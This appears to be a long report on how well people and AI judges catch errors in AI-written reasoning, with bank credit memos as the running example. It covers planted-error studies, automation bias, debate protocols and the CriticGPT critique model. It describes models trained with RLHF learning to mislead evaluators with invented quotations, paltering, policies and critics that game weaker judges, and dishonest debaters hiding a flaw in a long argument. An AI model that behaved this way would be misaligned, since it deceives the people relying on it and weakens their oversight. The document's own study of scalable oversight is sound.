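Readers who noticed an error rated their trust in the system at 1.99 on average, compared with 3.12 among readers who missed the error in a flawed text. Those who missed it trusted the system about as much as readers did when the text had no planted error (3.23).

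Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the texts by swapping a few words. A hedged version used words such as "perhaps" and "seems", and a confident one used phrases such as "without doubt". Readers flagged 50.4 percent of the hedged texts, 47.0 percent of the neutral ones and 40.5 percent of the confident ones, while their agreement and trust stayed about the same. These rates appear to include texts with sound reasoning, so part of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms. However, the effect was strongest for omissions, which suggests that a confident tone also led readers to miss real errors. A simple way for a bank to test this would be to tell its assistant to drop such phrases.

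Park and colleagues asked six AI models the same question about errors. Like people, the models had more trouble with omissions, catching between 30 and 68 percent of them, compared with 70 to 94 percent of the contradictions. In a separate test of the wording, an AI judge that was asked only whether the text contained an error caught 31 percent of the omissions. With definitions of the three error types, it caught 79 percent, and its false alarm rate stayed at 20 percent. When the instructions also told it to look for missing premises, it caught 90 percent, but its false alarm rate rose to 50 percent. The researchers did not test the longer instructions on people.

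The human detection rates may not apply to a bank. The participants were members of the public who made a single judgement about a moral question and had no file to check the text against, whereas a credit officer knows more and can look things up. In other respects the experiment was easier than real work, because it asked readers directly whether there was an error and most of the texts contained one. Officers get no such prompt, and most of their memos are probably sound. The measured rates may also be too low, because some participants may have noticed a missing step and thought it too obvious to mention.

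### What such a review would let through

Suppose a bank's reviewers do as well as these readers, and 100 of 1,000 memos omit something important. The reviewers flag about 39 of the 100 flawed memos and 15.5 percent of the 900 sound ones, or about 140. Of the 821 memos that pass, 61 are flawed, so review has reduced the flaw rate from 10 percent to about 7.4 percent. Only 22 percent of the flagged memos are flawed.

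The general formula, for an initial flaw rate p, a detection rate d and a false alarm rate f, is

flaw rate after review = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

At the 69 percent detection rate for contradictions, the flaw rate after review would be 3.9 percent. Review is therefore much more effective against some faults than others.

The formula also shows that more suspicious reviewers would barely lower the share of flawed memos among those they pass, because they would hold back many more sound memos along with the flawed ones. With the rates for texts whose verdict matched the test set, reviewers would catch 31 omissions and raise 36 false alarms, and 7.4 percent of the passed memos would be flawed. With the rates for the opposite verdict, they would catch 48 omissions and raise 243 false alarms, and 7.3 percent of the passed memos would be flawed.

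A second reviewer could check the memos that the first one passed. If the two made their mistakes independently, the flaw rate would fall to 5.4 percent, and together they would raise about 257 false alarms. That assumption is optimistic, because an omission that one reviewer misses is probably hard for the next to notice too.

### Models trained to win approval

A model's own errors may be harder to notice than planted ones if its training favours errors that people miss. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. A wrong output can earn a high rating if it looks right to the person rating it.

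*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared two models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to check each answer against the passage. The other model wrote programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to test each one. Participants earned more money for correct judgements.

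The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made their wrong outputs more convincing. Evaluators approved 41 percent of the wrong answers about passages before the training and 65 percent afterwards. When the training used general ratings from a public chatbot site instead, approval rose from 47 to 70 percent. Approval of faulty programs rose from 30 to 48 percent. The evaluators had not become lazier, since they used the full three minutes in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model.

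Wen and colleagues also looked at why people missed the errors. Before the training, the question-answering model sometimes argued for one option and then defended the other, which readers easily noticed. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more relevant. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so evaluators relied on a few simple tests of their own, which the faulty programs often passed. Training had rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

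Later work has cast doubt on whether ordinary training has this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original study's code and found what they consider major bugs. During training, the software cut the passages so short that the model usually lacked the information to determine the right answer, which left persuasion as its best strategy. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They did not repeat the study's human evaluation, whose results still show that people with a few minutes can do much worse against arguments shaped to win approval. It is still unclear how often normal development produces such arguments.

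*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some evidence that it can. RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48 percent, to more than 80 percent. In a test about products for sale, it also increased unverified claims, weasel words, empty rhetoric and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). Paltering is similar to the omissions that readers find hardest to notice. However, the study measured how often such language occurred and did not test whether anyone saw through it.

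### Doctors given wrong advice

Most experiments on professionals come from medicine. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had put errors into three of the six.

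The first group scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3 percent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The second group also chose the right diagnosis less often. About 70 percent of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some in the second group never saw the errors. If the scores cover all six cases and the harm was limited to the three with wrong advice, the average loss on those three was about 28 points.

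This result is a clear warning about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. But it probably overstates the bias somewhat, because the comparison group had correct advice on every case. Physicians with no advice might have scored between the two groups, so part of the difference may come from lacking correct advice rather than from following bad advice.

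Other research suggests that bad advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations made accuracy significantly lower than it was without AI. The review also finds that people defer more when an output is harder to check, and that explanations do not reliably protect them.

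Expertise offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* considers the clearest experimental estimate, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82.3 percent and 45.5 percent correctly.

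The radiologists saw a category without any reasoning, whereas physicians in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* were also shown a language model's reasoning. They diagnosed each case of rare blood disease, tried again after seeing the model's answer, and tried once more after seeing its chain of thought and analysis. When the model's response was biased, the physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse, and the chain of thought did not reduce this effect.

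The estimates are extremely imprecise. After physicians saw the reasoning, the odds ratio was 54, with a confidence interval from 7 to almost 7,000, so the study is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. The physicians also rated the biased responses lower. Some seem to have sensed that something was wrong without being able to correct it, and a bank that counted only corrected answers would miss this.

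### Finance and audit staff

No published trial seems to have measured how often bank or audit staff catch wrong AI advice. Research on auditors has focused more on their reluctance to accept AI advice. Gies College of Business (2026) describes two experiments on whether auditors become more willing to accept AI-supported advice after writing about their strongest professional skills. In an article for the Illinois CPA Society (2026), the researchers attribute this reluctance to a threat to auditors' professional identity and cite a survey in which 88 percent of auditors thought AI tools risked undermining professional judgement.

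An auditor who dislikes AI will not necessarily be a good challenger. Someone who rejects advice because a machine produced it will reject correct advice along with wrong advice, so both the detection rate and the false alarm rate would be high.

Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, propose two experiments more closely related to incentives. They predict that automating work with generative AI makes auditors less motivated, which worsens their judgement in later tasks. If they are right, a bank could weaken its reviewers' motivation and judgement by automating the interesting part of their job and leaving them only the checking.

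### How well people check human work

People also miss many errors in other people's work. In 1998, Fiona Godlee and colleagues put eight weaknesses into a medical paper and sent it to reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. Sara Schroter and colleagues ran a larger test in 2008, with about 600 reviewers and nine major errors per paper. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper.

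These detection rates, 25 and 29 percent, are lower than the rate for omissions in AI-written moral reasoning. But a reviewer who finds one fatal flaw may not list the others, and finding nine errors in a research paper is a different task from deciding whether a short text contains one.

Detection rates are higher in spreadsheet inspection. Raymond Panko asked 60 students to look for eight planted errors in a spreadsheet, first alone and then in groups of three. Individuals found 63 percent of the errors and groups found 83 percent. If the three members of a group missed errors independently, together they would find 1 − 0.37³, or 95 percent. The groups did much worse than that, perhaps partly because the same errors were hard for everybody.

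*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether people check AI more leniently than they check each other by holding the work constant and changing only its label. Each of 1,339 teachers in Greece saw a student's exercise with five answers, already marked right or wrong, and a proposed score of 5 out of 10. The score was plainly incorrect, because the exercise had either four right answers and a fair score of 8, or one right answer and a fair score of 2. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the score, and others that an AI system had.

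When the proposed score was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.39 points from the fair score, on average. They left almost half of the three-point error in place, although they only had to count the right answers. With the AI label, the average distance was 1.59 points, a raw difference of 0.20 points, or 14 percent. Goulas and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.30 points, or 22 percent, using a regression. When the score was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

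Teachers who rated the AI system's ability more highly corrected its overly harsh scores less, and younger, highly educated teachers who were confident with technology deferred to it most. A bank might well choose similar people to review its AI. The result about harsh scores also complicates the earlier expectation that loan officers will mainly question rejections, because they may assume that a strict AI system is competent. Only an experiment with loan officers could show whether this assumption outweighs the effect of their pay.

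The AI label made a moderate difference in one of the two cases, and teachers made large mistakes under both labels. Much of the problem seems to come from the difficulty of checking a finished answer, regardless of its source.

### What improves detection

The best-supported change is to have reviewers form a view before they see the AI's answer. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians were noticeably more likely to defer to an AI suggestion if they saw it before making their own judgement. Explanations from language models had a particularly strong effect when clinicians saw them first, so a persuasive memo may do more harm than a bare recommendation.

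For credit memos, the officer would have to write down a provisional decision before opening the draft. To save time, a bank could limit the procedure to large loans and a random sample of the others. The bank would also learn how often officers change their minds after reading the memo, and in which direction.

Training helps less than one might expect. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had just completed a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation, and short courses from Schroter's team hardly improved journal reviewers' performance. Experience in the subject seems to matter more. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging decisions, residents at the higher training level had about a tenth the odds of automation bias of those at the lower level. The study was small, but its result agrees with the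 mammogram study. This result is also a reason to worry about junior staff who learn to assess loans mainly by editing AI drafts.

Warnings that an AI can make mistakes have a modest effect, and they do not identify which answers are wrong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which 93 percent of participants who had read such a warning later said they had noticed mistakes, compared with 82 percent of the others. The two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong did not differ significantly.

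More specific warnings may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, who again received wrong recommendations in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial did not test the two cues separately, so the traffic light may account for most of the improvement. Human reviewers also get this kind of outside help in experiments on critiques and debate.

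Giving reviewers more time could plausibly help, but this is largely untested. Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators three or ten minutes and acknowledge that other limits might change the result. Extra time may help little if reviewers spend it rereading the model's text. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users of reasoning models to find the errors in a long chain of thought. The users complained about its length and repetition, and several could not trace its conclusions back to their premises. Some turned to web searches or their own knowledge to check it. A bank can make that kind of checking easier by linking every figure in a memo to its place in the accounts.

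Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that human review can exist in name only when reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to do it properly. They recommend that people who approve high-stakes outputs explain their decisions in their own words, and that systems force them to stop and think before important actions. A busy officer could still paste the same explanation into every file. The paper offers no new data.

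### Planting errors to measure reviewers

A bank can test which of these measures work for its own staff by planting flawed memos in the normal queue, as long as it removes them before anyone acts on them. It also needs the false alarm rate, which an independent grader can estimate from samples of the flagged and passed memos.

Measuring one reviewer's detection rate takes time. If a reviewer finds 39 of 100 planted errors, the true detection rate is probably between 29 and 49 percent. An employee who checks 200 summaries a day, two of them with a planted error, would need 50 working days to see 100 planted errors. Ten reviewers together would see that many in a week, but their pooled results would not show which of them needed help.

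Planting errors may also improve review, because it gives staff a reason to read carefully and makes errors less rare. But if staff learn to recognise the planted errors, they will score well while the bank remains poorly protected against real ones.

A more basic problem is that planted errors may be easier to find than the model's own. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI systems that write and test software, proposes a way to measure this. It divides the rate at which a reviewer misses the builder's own flaws by the rate at which the same reviewer misses flaws that someone planted independently:

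ρ = miss rate on the builder's own flaws / miss rate on planted flaws.

A value of 1 means the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the builder's, and a higher value means the reviewer and builder tend to fail on the same items.

Suppose half of a bank's loan files are simple and half are complicated. The assistant makes a serious error in 2 percent of the simple files and 18 percent of the complicated ones, or 10 percent overall. Officers miss 40 percent of the errors in simple files and 80 percent in complicated ones. If the bank plants errors evenly across all files, officers will miss 60 percent of them. But nine in ten of the assistant's own errors are in complicated files, so officers miss 76 percent of its errors overall (0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 80), about 1.27 times the rate for planted errors. From the planted errors, the bank would estimate that officers catch 40 percent of the assistant's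 errors, when they actually catch 24 percent.

The same thing can happen when people check other people's work, because some files are hard for everyone. Ghanem adds that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it. Training on human approval could raise the ratio further by removing only the errors that people notice.

A bank can estimate the real detection rate more accurately by planting the model's own mistakes. Experienced officers would first review a random sample of memos slowly against the full loan files and set aside the flawed ones. The bank would then change the names in those memos and return them to the queue for other reviewers. This method measures detection only for errors that a careful officer can find using the full file.

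## Debate between models before a human judge

Unaided readers often miss what AI-written reasoning leaves out. Debate adds a second AI system with a reason to point out these omissions. The two systems argue for opposite answers, and a person who knows less than they do decides which one wins.

### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. The simplest version works as follows:

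1. Both systems receive a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A person reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
5. One system's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to win.

After training on many such debates, a system can answer questions without debating. The proposal depends on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, honesty is the best way to win, and training should make the systems more honest. Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show whether the claim is true in a given setting.

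Two models might debate before a loan officer about the company from the earlier memo, whose $14 million of debt is 3.5 times its annual earnings of $4 million, within the bank's limit of four. The first debater argues for approval, citing this ratio and five years of growing sales. The second replies that a customer responsible for 45 percent of sales is leaving in March, and quotes the customer's letter from the loan file. If earnings fall in proportion to sales, they drop to $2.2 million and the ratio rises to 6.4. The first debater answers that the company has signed a contract with a new customer. The second quotes that contract, which replaces only half of the lost sales. Earnings would then be $3.1 million and the ratio 4.5, still above the limit. The first debater has no good reply, so the loan officer decides against approval.

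The officer had to check two documents and some arithmetic instead of the whole file. But each statement could have changed the officer's mind, and stopping after the third would have led to the wrong decision. Irving and colleagues therefore want a debate to continue until the losing side no longer believes another statement would help.

### Why a weak judge might be enough

A debate can be short because it follows one line of argument rather than covering everything relevant to the loan. Each debater picks the point most likely to defeat the other's last statement. If both choose well, the outcome reflects all the arguments they could have made.

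Irving and colleagues illustrate the theory with the task of counting the prime numbers in a very large range. The judge can check whether one number is prime but doesn't have time to check them all. The first debater, Alice, states the total for the range and for each half of it. The judge checks that the two halves add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, and the second debater, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half in two and states the total for each part, and the process repeats until a single number is left, which the judge checks. If Alice's totals were correct from the start, Bob has no error to point out. A range of about a million numbers takes 20 rounds, and a range of about a billion takes 30.

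The general result comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. A judge alone can settle only problems it can solve quickly. If one AI system supplies a solution, the judge can also settle problems whose solutions are quick to check. With a debate between perfect players, the judge can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Finding perfect play in many board games is a problem in this class.

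Irving and colleagues call their proof an analogy for actual debates, because real debaters are not perfect and people are not reliable algorithms. They worry that human judges might believe what they want to believe or fail to follow a long debate. The proof also gives the honest debater unrealistic computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes the need for the honest debater to simulate an exponential number of steps, but it requires a debater to write out the full argument in a form that people can check.

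### Experiments with a hidden text

In 2018, no AI system could argue well enough in ordinary language to test debate. Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information that the judge could not see, so that they would have an advantage even if they could not reason better than the judge. The researchers tried this with images of handwritten digits. A judging program that saw six random pixels recognised 59.4 percent of the digits. When two programs argued for different digits and took turns revealing pixels, the honest one won 88.9 percent of the time.

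Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested debate with human debaters and a text. The debaters, mostly students from New York University's debate team, read a science fiction story and argued for different answers to a hard question about it. The judge could not read the story but saw short quotations that the software had verified. After each round, the judge could ask questions, continue with a small loss of points, or stop and decide.

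For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, called a consultant. The researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half of the time. This setup represents a bad case of ordinary AI use, in which a persuasive system may be wrong and nobody contradicts it.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models and still hid the stories from the judge.

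| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | Correct without help | Correct with one adviser | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

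Debate helped in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, GPT-4 debated poorly and often repeated its quotations, but it was also bad at deceiving the judge when it advised alone. Human advisers who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40 percent of the time.

The mistakes had different causes too. In 52 percent of the wrong decisions with one human adviser, the judge never got the key evidence from the adviser. In 46 percent of the wrong decisions after human debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, which a better debater might have used. In a quarter of them, the judge had stopped after one round.

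Earlier experiments with one or two rounds of debate had found no benefit. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that Michael and colleagues credit their better result to longer debates, a judge who could not see the story at all, and the judge's freedom to ask questions. The explanation about questions looks doubtful, because Khan and colleagues found that judges who could ask questions did no better than those who only read the transcript.

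Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, because persuasiveness helped the honest side more, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. This result is the best evidence for the 2018 claim about lies, but it depends on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge would have no way of knowing. In a bank, software would have to confirm that each quotation is in the loan file.

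### The comparison with a judge working alone

A single adviser who is wrong half the time is a fairly easy baseline to beat, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) says that arrangement could itself induce automation bias. A bank would also want to know whether debate works better than having an officer study the question alone.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested this on nine tasks, with language models as judges. On tasks with a hidden article, most judges did better with debate than with neither the debate nor the article, and better still when they could read the article themselves. On tasks such as mathematics and logic, where nothing was hidden, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering directly, and the weakest judge did worse with it.

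These results suggest that much of the early benefit came from supplying missing facts. That could still help a loan officer who has no time to read a 300-page file. But if the officer can read the file, doing so may work better than watching two models debate it.

Kenton and colleagues also let the models choose their side, which is closer to normal use. Judges tended to accept a single adviser's choice whether it was right or wrong. In a debate, they were much better at noticing wrong choices, but they also rejected more right ones. Whether this trade is worthwhile for a bank depends on how much a bad loan costs it compared with turning down a good one.

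### Results from 2026

Those experiments all used models that are now old. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and hid no text from the judges. They collected 507 judgements from people recruited online, across several procedures. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had also measured judges' prior beliefs, in debates about COVID-19.

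Participants chose between two statements, read a debate with three short turns per side, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Among participants who questioned a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

The improvement is statistically significant but smaller than it looks. A coin flip would have been right half the time, so the judges ended up less than 8 percentage points better than guessing and were still wrong in more than four of ten cases.

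When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges' individual answers and took a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Letting the judges discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy. Judges who read debates alone or before a group discussion were right 61.3 percent of the time, and those among them who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74 percent of the time. A bank could therefore send debates that leave the officer unsure to a second officer, but about a quarter of the confident decisions would still be wrong if its officers did no better than these judges.

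Debate had mixed results with AI judges. When Carro and colleagues gave the judges no artificial prior beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though this drop may be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. In its version of debate, one model solves a programming or logic problem, and a second model, the critic, says whether it agrees and argues for its view. A weaker model, given all of this, then judges the solution. Debate helped in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two,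 the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it.

Elasky and colleagues point out that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible. If it is right, debate would help a junior loan officer more than an expert who already outperforms the critic, provided the junior officer knows how to check the critic's claims. No published experiment seems to have tested debate with expert judges.

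Elasky and colleagues also found that the critic's first statement supplied almost all of the benefit and that later rounds made no measurable difference. The loan example, in which the third and fourth statements each reversed the decision, may therefore be unusual. If it is, a bank could get most of the value from a single criticism at a lower cost.

Debate may also help in training, its original purpose. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the trained model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When a critic attacked each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model kept its accuracy. Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent with the critic, 72.6 percent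 without it, and 77.3 percent for training with the correct answers.

The critic could exploit the judge as well. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A 150-word limit fixed this, but sometimes left the critic too little room to explain a real flaw. The experiment did not test human judges, who may have different weaknesses.

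### One flaw in a very long argument

The most serious theoretical objection came from experiments in which people debated physics problems. Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters might know the conclusion was wrong without knowing which step was at fault. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

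The problem is easiest to see with a large number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that the number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, arguing that there are no factors below a certain value and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false but can't tell which without finding a factor, which may be practically impossible. Splitting the range further does not help, and a debater who guesses will nearly always challenge a true statement and lose.

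Suppose two models debate a loan application before a loan officer. The first defends approval with a cash-flow forecast of 2,000 linked steps, one of which contains a serious error. The second has learned from thousands of similar companies that the borrower will probably fail, but it can't find the error. If the officer checks 20 steps at random, the chance of finding it is 1 percent. Otherwise, every step the officer checks will pass, as it would in an honest forecast, so the officer usually can't tell the two apart.

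The honest side can't always avoid this by writing out a better argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a calculation that is short for an AI system may be far too long to write out in a form people can judge. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust such an argument only if it is small enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws.

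### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) answers this objection by giving the two sides different jobs. The prover states an answer and divides the argument for it into a few smaller claims. The estimator assigns probabilities to the claims, separately and together, but does not have to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim, says whether the estimate for it is too high or too low, and divides that claim in turn. This continues until the last claim is simple enough for a person to judge. The prover gains by showing that an estimate was wrong in the direction it named.

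Suppose the prover divides the faulty forecast into five parts, and neither side can tell which part contains the error. The estimator can rate the forecast as a whole as wrong while giving each part only a 20 percent chance of being faulty. The prover has to dispute one of these estimates without being able to locate the error, so it will probably pick a sound part, where the estimate is off by 20 points. If it divides that part into five and hides the flaw in the same way, the next estimate will be off by about 4 points, and the fifth by about 0.03 points. The prover therefore gains very little by hiding the flaw from everyone, including itself.

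Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can avoid losing on average to any dishonest prover while using not much more computation than the prover. The estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of claims in each division, so that number has to stay small.

For an honest prover to win, the protocol must assume that the prover can answer the smaller claims itself and that the argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed, fairly small number.

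Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. To overturn the majority, errors would have to reverse a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. A forecast that is right only if all 100 of its steps are right is much less stable. If exactly one step is wrong, and each is equally likely to be that step, then each has only a 1 percent chance of being wrong but the forecast is certain to fail, so ρ is 100.

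The estimator can still defeat false arguments when they are unstable, but an honest prover may also lose if every true argument it can find is a long, delicate chain. A lender using this procedure would sometimes reject a sound loan whose case depends on many things going right. That seems an acceptable tradeoff for safety, but it would make debate less useful for complicated loans.

The paper's first version defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main proof. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and became coauthors in the version dated July 2026. The theorem is still a mathematical result, and it doesn't establish that people can judge the final claims correctly or that training will produce good estimators.

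### Debate and the three conditions

Debate meets the incentive condition for effective challenge better than it meets the other two. A debater wins by finding an error, whereas an employee who approves memos may gain nothing from finding one. A model also does not tire or worry about offending the regional director who supports a loan. However, debaters are rewarded for persuading the judge, which is why the critic in the 2026 training experiment learned to write at length.

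The opponent is less independent than the debate format suggests. Irving and colleagues proposed using the same model on both sides, so that neither would be too strong for the other. Carro and colleagues also used copies of one model as the debaters in their experiments, and Kenton and colleagues did the same for the solver and critic they trained in 2026. Copies that argue against each other can still share a blind spot, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found highly correlated errors among judges drawn from a single model. If neither copy understands that the accounts include a one-off gain, neither will point it out to the officer.

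A debater can add to the reviewer's competence by pointing to the relevant page, but the reviewer still has to know enough to judge whether the contract supports the debater's claim. Debate also does not make written reasoning faithful, because a debater can show that the stated reasons for a loan are weak but not whether they produced the recommendation.

Debate falls furthest short of the supervisors' doctrine in its influence. As with other challenges to a model's outputs, the judge assesses one answer at a time, and the model stays unchanged. When debate is used in training, the verdicts do change the model, but the developer controls that process, and a bank that rents the model may have no part in it. Even in training, the judge can only reward one side. Nobody in the debate can say that the question was badly chosen, restrict the model to smaller loans or stop its use.

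A bank could use the transcripts the way it would use a record of overrides. If the second debater wins 30 of 200 debates by pointing out a missing customer contract, the validators have evidence of a fault in how the assistant reads loan files.

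## Critique models that help reviewers find errors

A critique model is an AI system that points out errors in another system's output. Critique is simpler than debate because no second system defends the answer. The reviewer gets a list of possible errors to check. That list may be most of what a reviewer needs, since Elasky and colleagues found that almost all the benefit of their debates came from the critic's first statement. Critique models mainly test the competence condition, because they offer knowledge or attention the reviewer lacks. They also test independence, because a critic may have the same blind spots as the model it checks.

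OpenAI researchers Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) first tried the idea in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, where they trained a model to criticise summaries of one aspect of a text. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism was that the kingdom is in a video game. People who saw the model's criticisms found about 50 percent more flaws than people who worked alone. When the summaries were deliberately misleading, people with the criticisms found the intended flaw 50 percent more often. But the models could apparently detect some flaws that their criticisms left out, so a lack of criticism is only weak evidence that an answer is sound.

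### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

The best-known critique model is CriticGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-4 to review computer code. OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on people's ratings of its answers, and the raters were missing bugs. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe how they trained the critic:

1. A contractor edits code that ChatGPT wrote, to insert subtle bugs.
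2. The contractor describes each bug as if reviewing someone else's code.
3. The contractor runs an existing critic three times and checks that it misses the bug at least once. (OpenAI did not enforce this strictly.)
4. The contractor compares three AI-written critiques of the altered code with one based on the contractor's own description, and rates each from 1 to 7.
5. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the overall ratings, and CriticGPT learns to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

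Contractors rated whether each critique included the known bug, whether it missed any other serious problem, and whether it contained a nitpick or an invented bug. They agreed much more often about the known bug than about the other questions, which is the main reason for planting bugs. Critics trained only on unaltered code did far worse in automated tests.

Planting errors also has a drawback. Before the researchers added a search step to its output, CriticGPT had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. A bank that trained a critic on errors planted in credit memos could get the same result.

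In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only from a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's path began with those characters, so files in a folder called "/safedir2" would also have passed. CriticGPT pointed this out, but it also made other criticisms and overstated how serious they were.

### People, CriticGPT and the two together

When other contractors compared critiques without knowing who had written them, they preferred AI-written critiques of planted bugs to human ones more than 80 percent of the time. For ChatGPT's own bugs, which an earlier rater had caught, they preferred CriticGPT's critique 63 percent of the time.

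CriticGPT also caught many more planted bugs than the human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. McAleese and colleagues think this was mostly because the reviewers wrote shorter critiques and did not know some of the libraries. They accept that some people could surely beat the model.

In another condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. For ChatGPT's own bugs, the results were as follows.

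| Who wrote the critique | Coverage of serious problems | Nitpicks and invented bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Much higher | Most |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

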